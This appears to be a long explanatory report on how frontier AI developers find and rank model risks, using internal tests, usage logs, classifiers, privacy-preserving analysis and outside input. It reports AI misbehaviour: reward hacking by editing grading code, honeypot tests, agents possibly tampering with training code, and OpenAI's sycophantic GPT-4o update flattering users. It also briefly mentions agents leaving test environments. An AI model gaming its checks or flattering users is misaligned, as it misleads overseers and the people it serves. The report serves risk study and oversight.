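# Who finds and ranks the risks of frontier AI models: developers' internal information and outside input

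## What does it mean to identify and rank the risks of an AI model?

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting letters, answering medical questions and writing software, and companies build it into many different products. The companies that train the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier AI developers; EU law calls them providers. These models can also help criminals or mislead patients, so before releasing a model, developers try to work out what harm it could do, and they keep looking afterwards. Risk identification means finding, recognising and describing what could go wrong, its source and its consequences. Risk prioritisation means ranking those risks to decide which get attention, money and safeguards first.

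Aviation and nuclear power have had formal methods for identifying and ranking risks for decades, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes general standards. These standards define "risk" in two ways. In ISO 31000, which covers any organisation and any activity, risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so it includes the chance of missing a sales target. In the ISO guide for safety standards, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led survey, puts the safety meaning first.

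### Five steps and one example

Ziosi and colleagues divide the work into five steps: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot that writes fluent, persuasive prose in dozens of languages, and scammers would find it useful for writing to their victims.

Before looking for risks, the developer plans the assessment by setting its scope (which model, which products, which users), stating what the model is for, and fixing the criteria for an acceptable risk. A plan that covers only the chatbot's obvious purpose, office correspondence, will miss fraud. Ziosi and colleagues argue that the scope must include unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and observe that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The plan also determines whose losses count. If it names only paying customers, it leaves out the pensioner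 who has never used the chatbot but receives a forged bank letter written with it.

The developer then identifies the details of the risk. The risk source is the model's ability to write convincingly in a language the swindler does not speak. The event is a victim believing the message and sending money, and the consequences are financial loss and distress. The developer also notes the controls already in place, such as training the model to refuse open requests for scam letters. Engineers have structured techniques for this step, such as the fishbone diagram, which starts from the bad outcome and works backward through possible causes. Here, it leads from an emptied bank account to a believable message, then to a model that agreed to write it and an account that nobody checked. The Structured What-If Technique is a guided brainstorm that uses prompt words such as "timing" or "amount". For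 example, "amount" might lead the group to ask what happens if the user requests ten thousand variants of a love letter instead of one.

Risk analysis means estimating how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Ziosi and colleagues outline a scenario for a related crime, in which a criminal group with moderate resources attacks small firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group uses AI to collect email addresses, write the malicious code and draft phishing messages that trick employees into letting the code in. Each step takes less skill and time than before, so attacks become more frequent, more of them succeed, and losses grow. Analysts put numbers, or at least words like "likely", on each link in this chain of events. These estimates need a baseline, because swindlers wrote persuasive letters long before chatbots existed. Many developers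 therefore estimate marginal risk, the harm a model adds compared with some alternative. If each developer uses its rivals' latest models as the alternative, every new model can seem to add little risk even as the total risk grows.

Evaluation compares the estimate with the criteria from the planning step. Older industries use numerical criteria. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. They set these out in published policies known as safety frameworks. The thresholds measure capability rather than risk. Getting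 from a capability such as "writes phishing messages as well as a professional" to a risk such as "adds $100 million a year to victims' losses" requires knowledge of swindlers, banks and victims that no test of the model provides.

Mitigation reduces a risk that the evaluation found unacceptable. Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard through design. If they can't, they add guards, and they warn the user only as a last resort. Design does little to prevent fraud, because a model uses the same skill to write a good scam letter as a good sales letter. The developer therefore relies on guards: refusals, filters on what the model writes, and bans on suspicious accounts. It then reassesses the risk and repeats the cycle until the remaining risk is acceptable or it decides not to release the model.

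Ranking draws on both analysis and evaluation, and it takes judgment as well as calculation. In an invented example, fraud using the model has a 90% chance of costing victims $100 million next year, and an attack on a power grid with the model's help has a 0.1% chance of costing $100 billion. Multiplying probability by severity gives expected losses of $90 million for fraud and $100 million for the grid attack. But hardly any evidence could rule out a 0.05% chance of the grid attack instead, which would cut its expected loss to $50 million and put fraud well ahead. Someone who fears catastrophe above all will rank the grid attack first with either estimate, while someone who runs a helpline for fraud victims may not. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and make estimates look more precise than they are. They also doubt that harms as different as lost money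 and violated rights can be measured on one scale.

The results go into a risk register. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a register as a repository of risks with their priority, owners and mitigation plans. Ziosi and colleagues would add the scope and assumptions, the identification method and a history of changes, so that an auditor can trace how an entry came about. An entry for the fraud example might read as follows.

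| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Swindlers use the model to write messages that persuade people to send money |
| Source | Fluent, persuasive writing in languages the swindler does not speak |
| Consequences | Financial loss and distress, mostly for people who do not use the model |
| Existing controls | Refusal of open requests for scam letters; account bans |
| Priority | High: frequent, with moderate loss per case |
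| Owner | Head of the misuse team |
| Mitigation plan | Detect bulk requests for near-identical personal messages |
| Scope and assumptions | Text only; the developer's own app only |
| Method and version | What-if workshop; third version, after the first user reports |

The entry in the scope row goes out of date as soon as the developer adds a voice mode or sells access to a company that builds the model into a dating site.

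### The parties

That company is a downstream developer, one of many that build products on a model they did not train. It may know the swindler's name and payment details, while the model's developer sees only requests from a dating site. Users can report harmful answers, but a swindler has no reason to. Affected stakeholders, such as the pensioner with the forged letter, are the people a model's use can harm or benefit, whether or not they use it themselves.

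Third-party evaluation is a test or review of a model or company by an organisation independent of the developer. Some of these independent evaluators are embedded evaluators, who have close to the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. Regulators write and enforce the rules. In some places they also receive reports of serious incidents, which are events involving a model that led to grave harm and that a law or code requires the developer to report.

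### Internal information and outside input

Ziosi and colleagues distinguish two sources of evidence for risk analysis. Internal evidence comes from the developer's own tests of what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and where its safeguards fail. External evidence comes from independent assessments and from what happens once people use the model. It can reveal new risks, and it also checks the developer's results, which nobody else has verified.

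Usage data are hard to classify as internal or external. Ziosi and colleagues count them as external information because the use takes place outside the company. But many of the records are on the developer's servers, and outsiders learn what is in them only when the developer chooses to publish. When the question is who can see a risk, these logs therefore count as internal. Internal information here means what a developer knows from its own tests, training records, staff and logs. It includes telemetry, the data that software records automatically about how people use a model and how the model behaves, including use inside the company. Outside input means findings, advice or demands from anyone the developer does not control. Post-market monitoring, which gathers information about a model's behaviour and effects after release, needs both internal information and outside input.

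Fraud shows how a developer's usage data can help identify a risk but is less useful for ranking it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and less obviously the work of a non-native speaker. The company could see the messages as the scammers composed them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than others use it to commit them, and reports evidence of such checks millions of times a month. Outsiders can't recalculate that ratio without the logs. The ratio is also a poor measure of harm, because one successful scam can take a victim's savings, while one check may only confirm what the user already suspected.

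The police, rather than the developer, record losses from AI-enabled fraud. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 listed 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams, which cost victims $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The true figure may be higher. The bureau confirmed the use of AI in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, according to iTnews's *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims can rarely tell who or what wrote a message, and Bengio and colleagues add that embarrassment keeps people and institutions from reporting AI-enabled fraud. The developer's records of conversations are therefore separate from the police's records of losses, and neither shows how much of the money scammers would have taken without AI.

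### Why general-purpose models are hard cases

The standard methods were developed for machines with a known purpose. A safety engineer starts from the intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Its capabilities depend on the user's instructions, the tools a product connects to it and any further training by a downstream company. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to distinguish the maker of a system from its customer, and that the field has no standard way to list which products depend on which models. Risks that arise where one company's system depends on another's can then go unnoticed.

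Timing is another difficulty, because developers often assess a model early in its life, while many harms emerge only after other companies have built it into applications that large numbers of people use. For example, a test can show that a chatbot writes a convincing forged letter, but the damage depends on mailing lists, payment systems and how fast a bank freezes a transfer.

There is also little history to learn from. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on voluntary reports, so they favour events that attracted attention over those that were most probable or most severe, and they cannot include events that have not happened yet. Safeguards have short track records too, so the "existing controls" row of a risk register is less dependable for an AI model than for an airline. The shortage of data is worse for some risks than others. Losses from fraud were well documented before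 chatbots, but Ziosi and colleagues note that no relevant historical data exist for a model escaping human control.

Ziosi and colleagues name the parties they consider best placed to work on each open problem they describe. Five of the problems concern identification. Developers' own teams appear in all five lists, always alongside other parties. Third-party evaluators appear in three lists, regulators in two, and users and affected stakeholders in only one, for the problem of anticipating consequences early. Assigning research questions in this way is a weaker claim than assigning duties inside a company, but Ziosi and colleagues evidently do not think developers can solve the problems of identification by themselves.

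### Seeing, judging and answering

Arguments about AI risk often confuse three separate questions: who can see a risk, who should judge how much it matters, and who must answer for it. For example, the developer may be the first to notice an account that sends out ten thousand near-identical love letters. That doesn't mean the developer should decide how much fraud to accept in exchange for a less restrictive chatbot, or that it alone should compensate the victims when a dating site ignored complaints and a bank let the payments through.

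*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an organisation take on the risk tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain of companies. The rule is practical, but a careless reading could give fewer tasks to a company that has less information because it never looked for risks. The profile partly addresses this problem by also counting an organisation's opportunity to develop the capability.

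*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should in principle set the acceptable level of risk through democratically legitimate processes, as the US aviation authority does for catastrophic accidents. The paper adds that without such a regulator, developers set this level implicitly when they choose which safeguards to build. The EU's Code of Practice, published later that year, covers the assessment of "systemic risks", the legal term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

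Campos and colleagues want each risk to have an owner inside the company who is responsible for managing it. Naming an owner does not determine whom a harmed person can sue. Bengio and colleagues describe the legal position as uncertain, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility.

The simplest argument for relying on the developer is that it knows the most and can act the fastest. It knows what went into the training data, which safety problems arose during development and how the model did on tests nobody else has seen. It can run models the public cannot yet use and change a safeguard without asking anyone. Some of what it knows, such as a working method for getting past its filters, would do damage if it became public.

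The simplest argument for outside input starts with developers' incentives. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a hasty release falls on people who aren't its customers. Its staff also search mainly for dangers they have already thought of, which is why Campos and colleagues want third parties to probe models without a fixed list of risks, and want developers to promise not to suppress the third parties' findings. Some evidence also never reaches the developer, such as a pensioner's account of the letter that fooled her or her bank's record of where the money went.

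## What can a developer learn from its own tests and usage data?

During training, a developer's evidence about a model comes almost entirely from tests. Once staff start using it for their own work, the developer also has logs of what the model did for them. After release, the logs also include conversations with outside users, far more than any team could read.

### Tests during training and before release

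Testers measure a new model's capability by giving it tasks of known difficulty, such as repairing faulty software. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look less capable than it is, so developers also test "helpful-only" versions that lack this training. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) mentions a virology trial in which Anthropic used a helpful-only version of its Mythos Preview model. The comparison groups had an older model or no AI help. The difference between the groups' results is the model's uplift, which is about as close as a test comes to measuring marginal risk. Outsiders can run such a trial only if the developer gives them the helpful-only version.

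Testers study a model's behaviour with honeypots, which are staged situations where the model could misbehave and nobody appears to be watching. For example, they might leave a password where the model will find it during an unrelated task. Training also produces evidence, because a model is scored on each task and sometimes earns its score through a shortcut, such as editing the program that grades its code. Engineers call this reward hacking.

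Delaney and colleagues sort such evidence by means, motive and opportunity. Capability tests show whether a model has the means to do harm on its own initiative. Honeypots and reward-hacking incidents give evidence about its motive, and its permissions inside the company determine its opportunity. Under this scheme, harm requires all three, so a worrying honeypot result matters more for a model that can change the company's training code than for one that only drafts emails.

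Pre-release tests are often harder than ordinary use, which limits what developers can conclude from the scores. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a test of an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 mental-health conversations, chosen because they were likely to draw out bad answers. The update behaved as OpenAI wanted in 92% of them, against 27% for the previous version. These scores are good evidence that the update is better, but OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent everyday traffic, so they can't be used to estimate how many distressed people will get a bad answer.

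### Reasoning records and agent logs

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users may see only a summary, but the developer can keep the full text. If a model cheats on a coding task, the finished code may look fine, but the reasoning may contain a plan to edit the grading program. The reasoning is only useful to the developer if it is related to how the model reached its answer. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) therefore want developers to publish results from tests of faithfulness (whether the written reasoning matches the process behind the answer) and monitorability (whether a monitor reading it can catch misbehaviour).

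Agent logs cover longer stretches of work. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Inside AI companies, agents write software, run experiments, generate training data and test other models. A log can record the commands an agent ran, the files it opened and the warnings it set off. A developer can use these logs to work out how long its agents usually run without human steering, and what share of the changes to its training software a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose both. The share reviewed matters because an agent that tampered with training data or code could also damage the next model. Delaney and colleagues warn that such damage could compound and be hard to detect.

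Developers often use a model internally well before the public knows about it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. During such periods, the developer's logs are almost the only record of how the model behaves in real work and what employees do with it. Delaney and colleagues ask for the number of people with access and for records of security violations, because an employee with a helpful-only model has a powerful tool that won't refuse harmful requests.

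Much of what these logs contain is too minor for a formal incident report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives near-misses and false positives as examples and recommends sharing them voluntarily. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

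### Misuse classifiers and rare events

After release, developers first check most conversations with a classifier, a program that scores text for signs of a banned use. When the score passes a set level, the system can block the answer or queue the conversation for human review. Classifiers need little enough computing power to run on every conversation, but they work less well for the uses developers fear most, because those uses are very rare.

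Suppose people have 1 billion conversations with a chatbot, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. Suppose also that a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 999,999 | 998,999,001 | 999,999,000 |
| Total | 1,000,989 | 998,999,011 | 1,000,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged conversation is really dangerous is 990 ÷ 1,000,989, or about one in a thousand. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each flag, reviewing them all takes more than 33,000 hours, a year's work for about 20 people.

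The developer could set a stricter cut-off. Suppose the classifier then wrongly flags only 0.001% of harmless conversations but catches 70% of the dangerous ones. Reviewers would have about 10,700 flags to read, and about one in 15 would be real, but the system would miss 300 dangerous conversations instead of 10. OpenAI describes the same trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe conversations that the system detects). It accepts some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

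A second, slower check on the flagged conversations would help. If it kept 95% of the true flags and cleared 99% of the false ones, reviewers would see about 940 dangerous conversations among 11,000. This optimistically assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged job applications, perhaps because all the personal details made them look like attempts to track someone. The classifiers also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A second model might wrongly flag the same text.

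Rarity also makes it hard to estimate how common a harm is. In the example, a developer who counted flags would report about a million dangerous conversations instead of a thousand. Subtracting the expected false flags works only if the developer knows the error rate very precisely. If the true rate were 0.11% instead of 0.10%, there would be another 100,000 false flags, a hundred times the number of dangerous conversations.

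### Account investigations and user reports

Investigators look at the people behind an account, whereas classifiers are usually applied to a conversation. Anthropic's page *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators review suspicious activity, identify who is responsible where the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve its defences.

An account's history can reveal much more than any single request. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose accounts used invented personas, including Chinese immigrants, to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media sites, and for help extracting usernames and formatting worksheets. Many office workers make similar requests, but the operators also asked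 ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports, so OpenAI could read their own descriptions of the operation's security precautions.

Some investigations begin with an outside tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that started the company's investigation of a Cambodia-based group running romance, investment, gambling and impersonation scams. Usage data can also help a developer find related activity elsewhere online. In a February 2026 case, OpenAI found online activity that matched tactics a user had described to ChatGPT and was aimed at dissidents and critics of China around the world.

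User reports, such as complaints and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, help a developer find problems that users notice and dislike, but they can mislead when a user likes a harmful answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some, Claude endorsed elaborate persecution stories; in others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-up ratings than average. A developer that ranked problems by complaints would put these near the bottom.

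### How privacy-preserving usage analysis works

Classifiers look for known problems, so to find unknown ones a developer has to look through ordinary conversations. Millions of these arrive each day, and they contain medical worries and business secrets. In 2024 Anthropic responded to this problem with Clio, which uses language models to read the conversations and shows analysts only summaries of large groups of them. The scam letters from the previous section show how it works. Suppose several hundred accounts ask Claude for love letters from an engineer on an oil rig who urgently needs money for a flight home.

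First, a model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Each answer is called a facet. The model has instructions to leave out private details, so a request for a letter to a named widow in Leeds might become "write a romantic message that asks for travel money". Ordinary code computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages.

Next, another model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, *k*. It picks *k* starting points, assigns each embedding to the nearest point, and moves each point to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Letters about a cancelled flight and letters about a lost passport can end up in the same group even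 if they share no phrases.

A larger model then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summaries that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues also count facts about a village of 100 people or a business of 15 as private. The system then arranges the groups into broader categories and displays them on a map. Analysts can colour the map by measures such as how often Claude refused, and look closely at any group that seems odd.

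Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 invented transcripts whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final summaries contained private data. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

Anthropic applies different rules when it uses the system to enforce its policies. It keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. This is how it found a network of automated accounts asking for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No single conversation broke its policies, so a classifier that judged conversations one at a time had nothing to flag. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them and removed them.

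Anthropic also used the system to check its classifiers. A model scored a random sample of conversations for how concerning they were, and analysts looked for groups of conversations where the scores disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group requesting an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Across groups, the model's scores and the classifiers' flags had a correlation of 0.71. This is somewhat reassuring, but both measures are automated, and Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's scores as the truth.

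Because the method works by grouping, it can find a thousand fake engineers but can't find a harm that happens only once, such as a single person seeking help with a biological weapon. A classifier can catch that person if its designers anticipated the request, but it also flags some harmless requests.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Outside researchers and Anthropic disagree about how well its published results protect users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of the system that extracted medical histories from up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations it targeted. Anthropic considers such attacks impractical against its real traffic. It commissioned an audit from a team at Imperial College London, which could not identify any user in the data the company was about to publish. Annamalai and colleagues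 are not persuaded that the audit rules out their attack, and think only formal guarantees are enough. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar system with such a guarantee, called differential privacy, which means that the published results hardly change whether or not any one person's conversation is included.

### What usage data show in 2026

Most of what Anthropic publishes from its usage data concerns ordinary use. *How scientists use Claude* (2026), for example, analyses 207,000 research sessions. Suspicious use can be a very small share of conversations. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, users asked whom or what to vote for in 0.01%, and 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules. That last share is at most about five conversations, which supports the claim that violations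 are rare but is too few to compare one month with the next.

*Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that elections and voting accounted for more than 5% of US conversations with Claude by election day, roughly ten times the earlier share. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide when it came to judicial races and ballot measures. No rule forbids that, and a misuse classifier would have no reason to flag it, but someone worried about AI's influence on voters would want to know about it.

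Sharma and colleagues used the same system to look for psychological harm in 1.5 million conversations. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user. These are estimates of potential harm, because the researchers could study only single conversations and mostly could not see what users did afterwards. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect a change in the models or in who left ratings, but the data are not enough to tell which.

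OpenAI's best-known estimates come from October 2025 and concern three mental-health risks.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

To produce these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and then estimated how often the signs appeared in users' real conversations. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the first two shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The categories overlap, so the shares can't be added together. The two suicide figures also measure different things, because the share of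 users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

The base-rate problem applies to these numbers. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 0.05% of users each week, most of the 0.07% would be mistakes. In its post, OpenAI gives no error rate for its detection, but warns that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly and that the estimates may change materially. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT causes distress or simply has so many users that some are already unwell.

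The estimates are still hard to dismiss. Even if the suicide estimate were ten times too high, the true figure would still be 120,000 people a week, and nobody outside the company could have produced even a rough count. OpenAI also reported that, after its update, answers that fell short of its standards became 65% to 80% less frequent across the three areas. It did not publish the starting rate, so readers can't calculate how many bad answers remain. The standards also leave room for disagreement, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Prevalence estimates don't settle what a company legally owes a user whom its systems have flagged.

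### What misuse reports count

Developers' reports on deliberate misuse describe individual cases, not rates. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing such reports, and October 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, which The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists as cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud and illicit distillation. Illicit distillation is the unauthorised use of a model's answers to train another model.

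According to The Next Web, only one of the cases, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This might be because those models have better safeguards or fewer users, or because their abusers are harder to catch. A developer can't distinguish between these explanations using only the cases it detected, because it can't count the operations it missed.

The reports are better evidence of how criminals work. In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that criminals were adding AI to old methods to move faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year. It concluded that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations and becoming more dangerous as a result. Both findings can be true, because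 a criminal can become more dangerous by using familiar methods faster and with less skill. But Anthropic's analysis included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Attackers who used Claude throughout an operation probably left more detail than those who asked a question or two, which would make late-stage use look more common than it is.

### Deciding what to look for

All of these methods require someone to choose a question first. OpenAI's process, for example, defines a problem before measuring it. In October 2025, the company announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. ChatGPT was almost three years old by then, and its logs had presumably contained such conversations for much of that time.

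Clustering also depends on what an analyst thinks to ask, because the groups emerge from answers to a question the analyst wrote. If the question is what task the user wants done, the fake engineer's letters may land in a large "romantic writing" group with those of people who want help with sincere love letters. The scam stands out if the question is whether the user writes to many people under one invented identity, but an analyst who isn't already thinking about fraud is unlikely to ask that.

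A badly chosen question can also lead a developer to find a problem that doesn't exist. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic imagines a researcher who asks about every user's attitude to running. Claude has to answer for every conversation, so it may conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because reading is a stationary activity. Similarly, Claude may report problems that didn't occur if a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing".

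The system also tends to overstate harm by design. Its instructions favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic accepts this because it helps reveal real harms, but advises researchers not to use the groups to estimate how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data will also produce different groups. The 94% accuracy figure from 2024 applies only to the topics of conversations, as Anthropic did not validate judgments about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions in that study.

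Errors of this kind are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by rewriting their questions over several weeks. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let outside teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, choose the questions. Each team received results from about 250,000 conversations, but could test its questions beforehand only on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, where casual and creative use is less common.

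Even so, the outside researchers found something new by asking their own questions. The Stanford team asked what kinds of work people delegate to Claude and found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. The exact share depends on how Claude applied that definition. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly delegate low-stakes tasks. Anthropic had held records of similar conversations for years, and it acknowledges that its partners pursued research it would not have thought to design.

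## What does a developer's own information miss?

A developer can miss a harm for three reasons. It may not have access to the evidence, its staff may misread the evidence they have, or it may have commercial reasons to measure, study or publish something else. These causes often combine, but they need different remedies. For example, a better test won't give the developer records it never receives.

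### Missing data

The largest gap is in information about how downloadable models are used. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, and the company gets no record of what they do with it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, used such a model in July 2026 to investigate a break-in to its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with commercial models on the providers' servers, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying attack commands from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on their own machines, and none of the attack data left the company. GLM-5.2's developer had no logs of this use, and it would also have had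 none if the intruder had run the model this way.

Developers also lack some data about models on their own servers. Many business customers connect their software to a model through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving answers. Some have agreements that the developer won't keep their data, so its staff can't later search for patterns that nobody suspected at the time. Even when the developer keeps the requests, it sees only part of the customer's product. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out that many of the protections in a developer's own app may be absent when another company uses the model through an API. They found little or no published research on how many of these companies add their own protections, or how well they do it. They also criticise Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing usage, for covering users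 of the company's app but not its API customers.

Other harm happens after the conversation ends. A log can show that a chatbot advised someone to stop taking a medicine, but rarely whether they did or what happened next. People who never used the model, such as the pensioner with the forged bank letter, leave no log.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI had plenty of data about an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, but misread the data. It rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

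Part of the cause was a change in training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

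Two kinds of evidence then favoured release. Automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave a small group of users the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on thumbs ratings, which had also helped to train the update. If the model had learned to earn a thumbs-up through flattery, flattery would also improve its results in the test, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was good for its users. Sharma and colleagues later found the same weakness in users' ratings of Claude.

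The evidence against release came from experienced staff, who chat with each new model before launch in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company was also researching emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that work had not yet produced a test that a new model had to pass. OpenAI weighed favourable numbers against a few testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

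Users soon noticed the excessive flattery, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. It also wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users could like the update in a test and object to it within days, perhaps because a single flattering answer is pleasant and the pattern becomes obvious only after several.

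OpenAI then changed its release process. The safety tests that could block a release had dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were poorly suited to detecting harm to ordinary users. The company promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. For some updates, it would consider letting volunteers try the model before release. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had become much more common over the previous year.

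### The agents that left their test environments in 2026

ChatGPT's users could see its flattery for themselves, but the failures of 2026 began inside developers' own systems, so outsiders couldn't see them until AI agents reached other companies.

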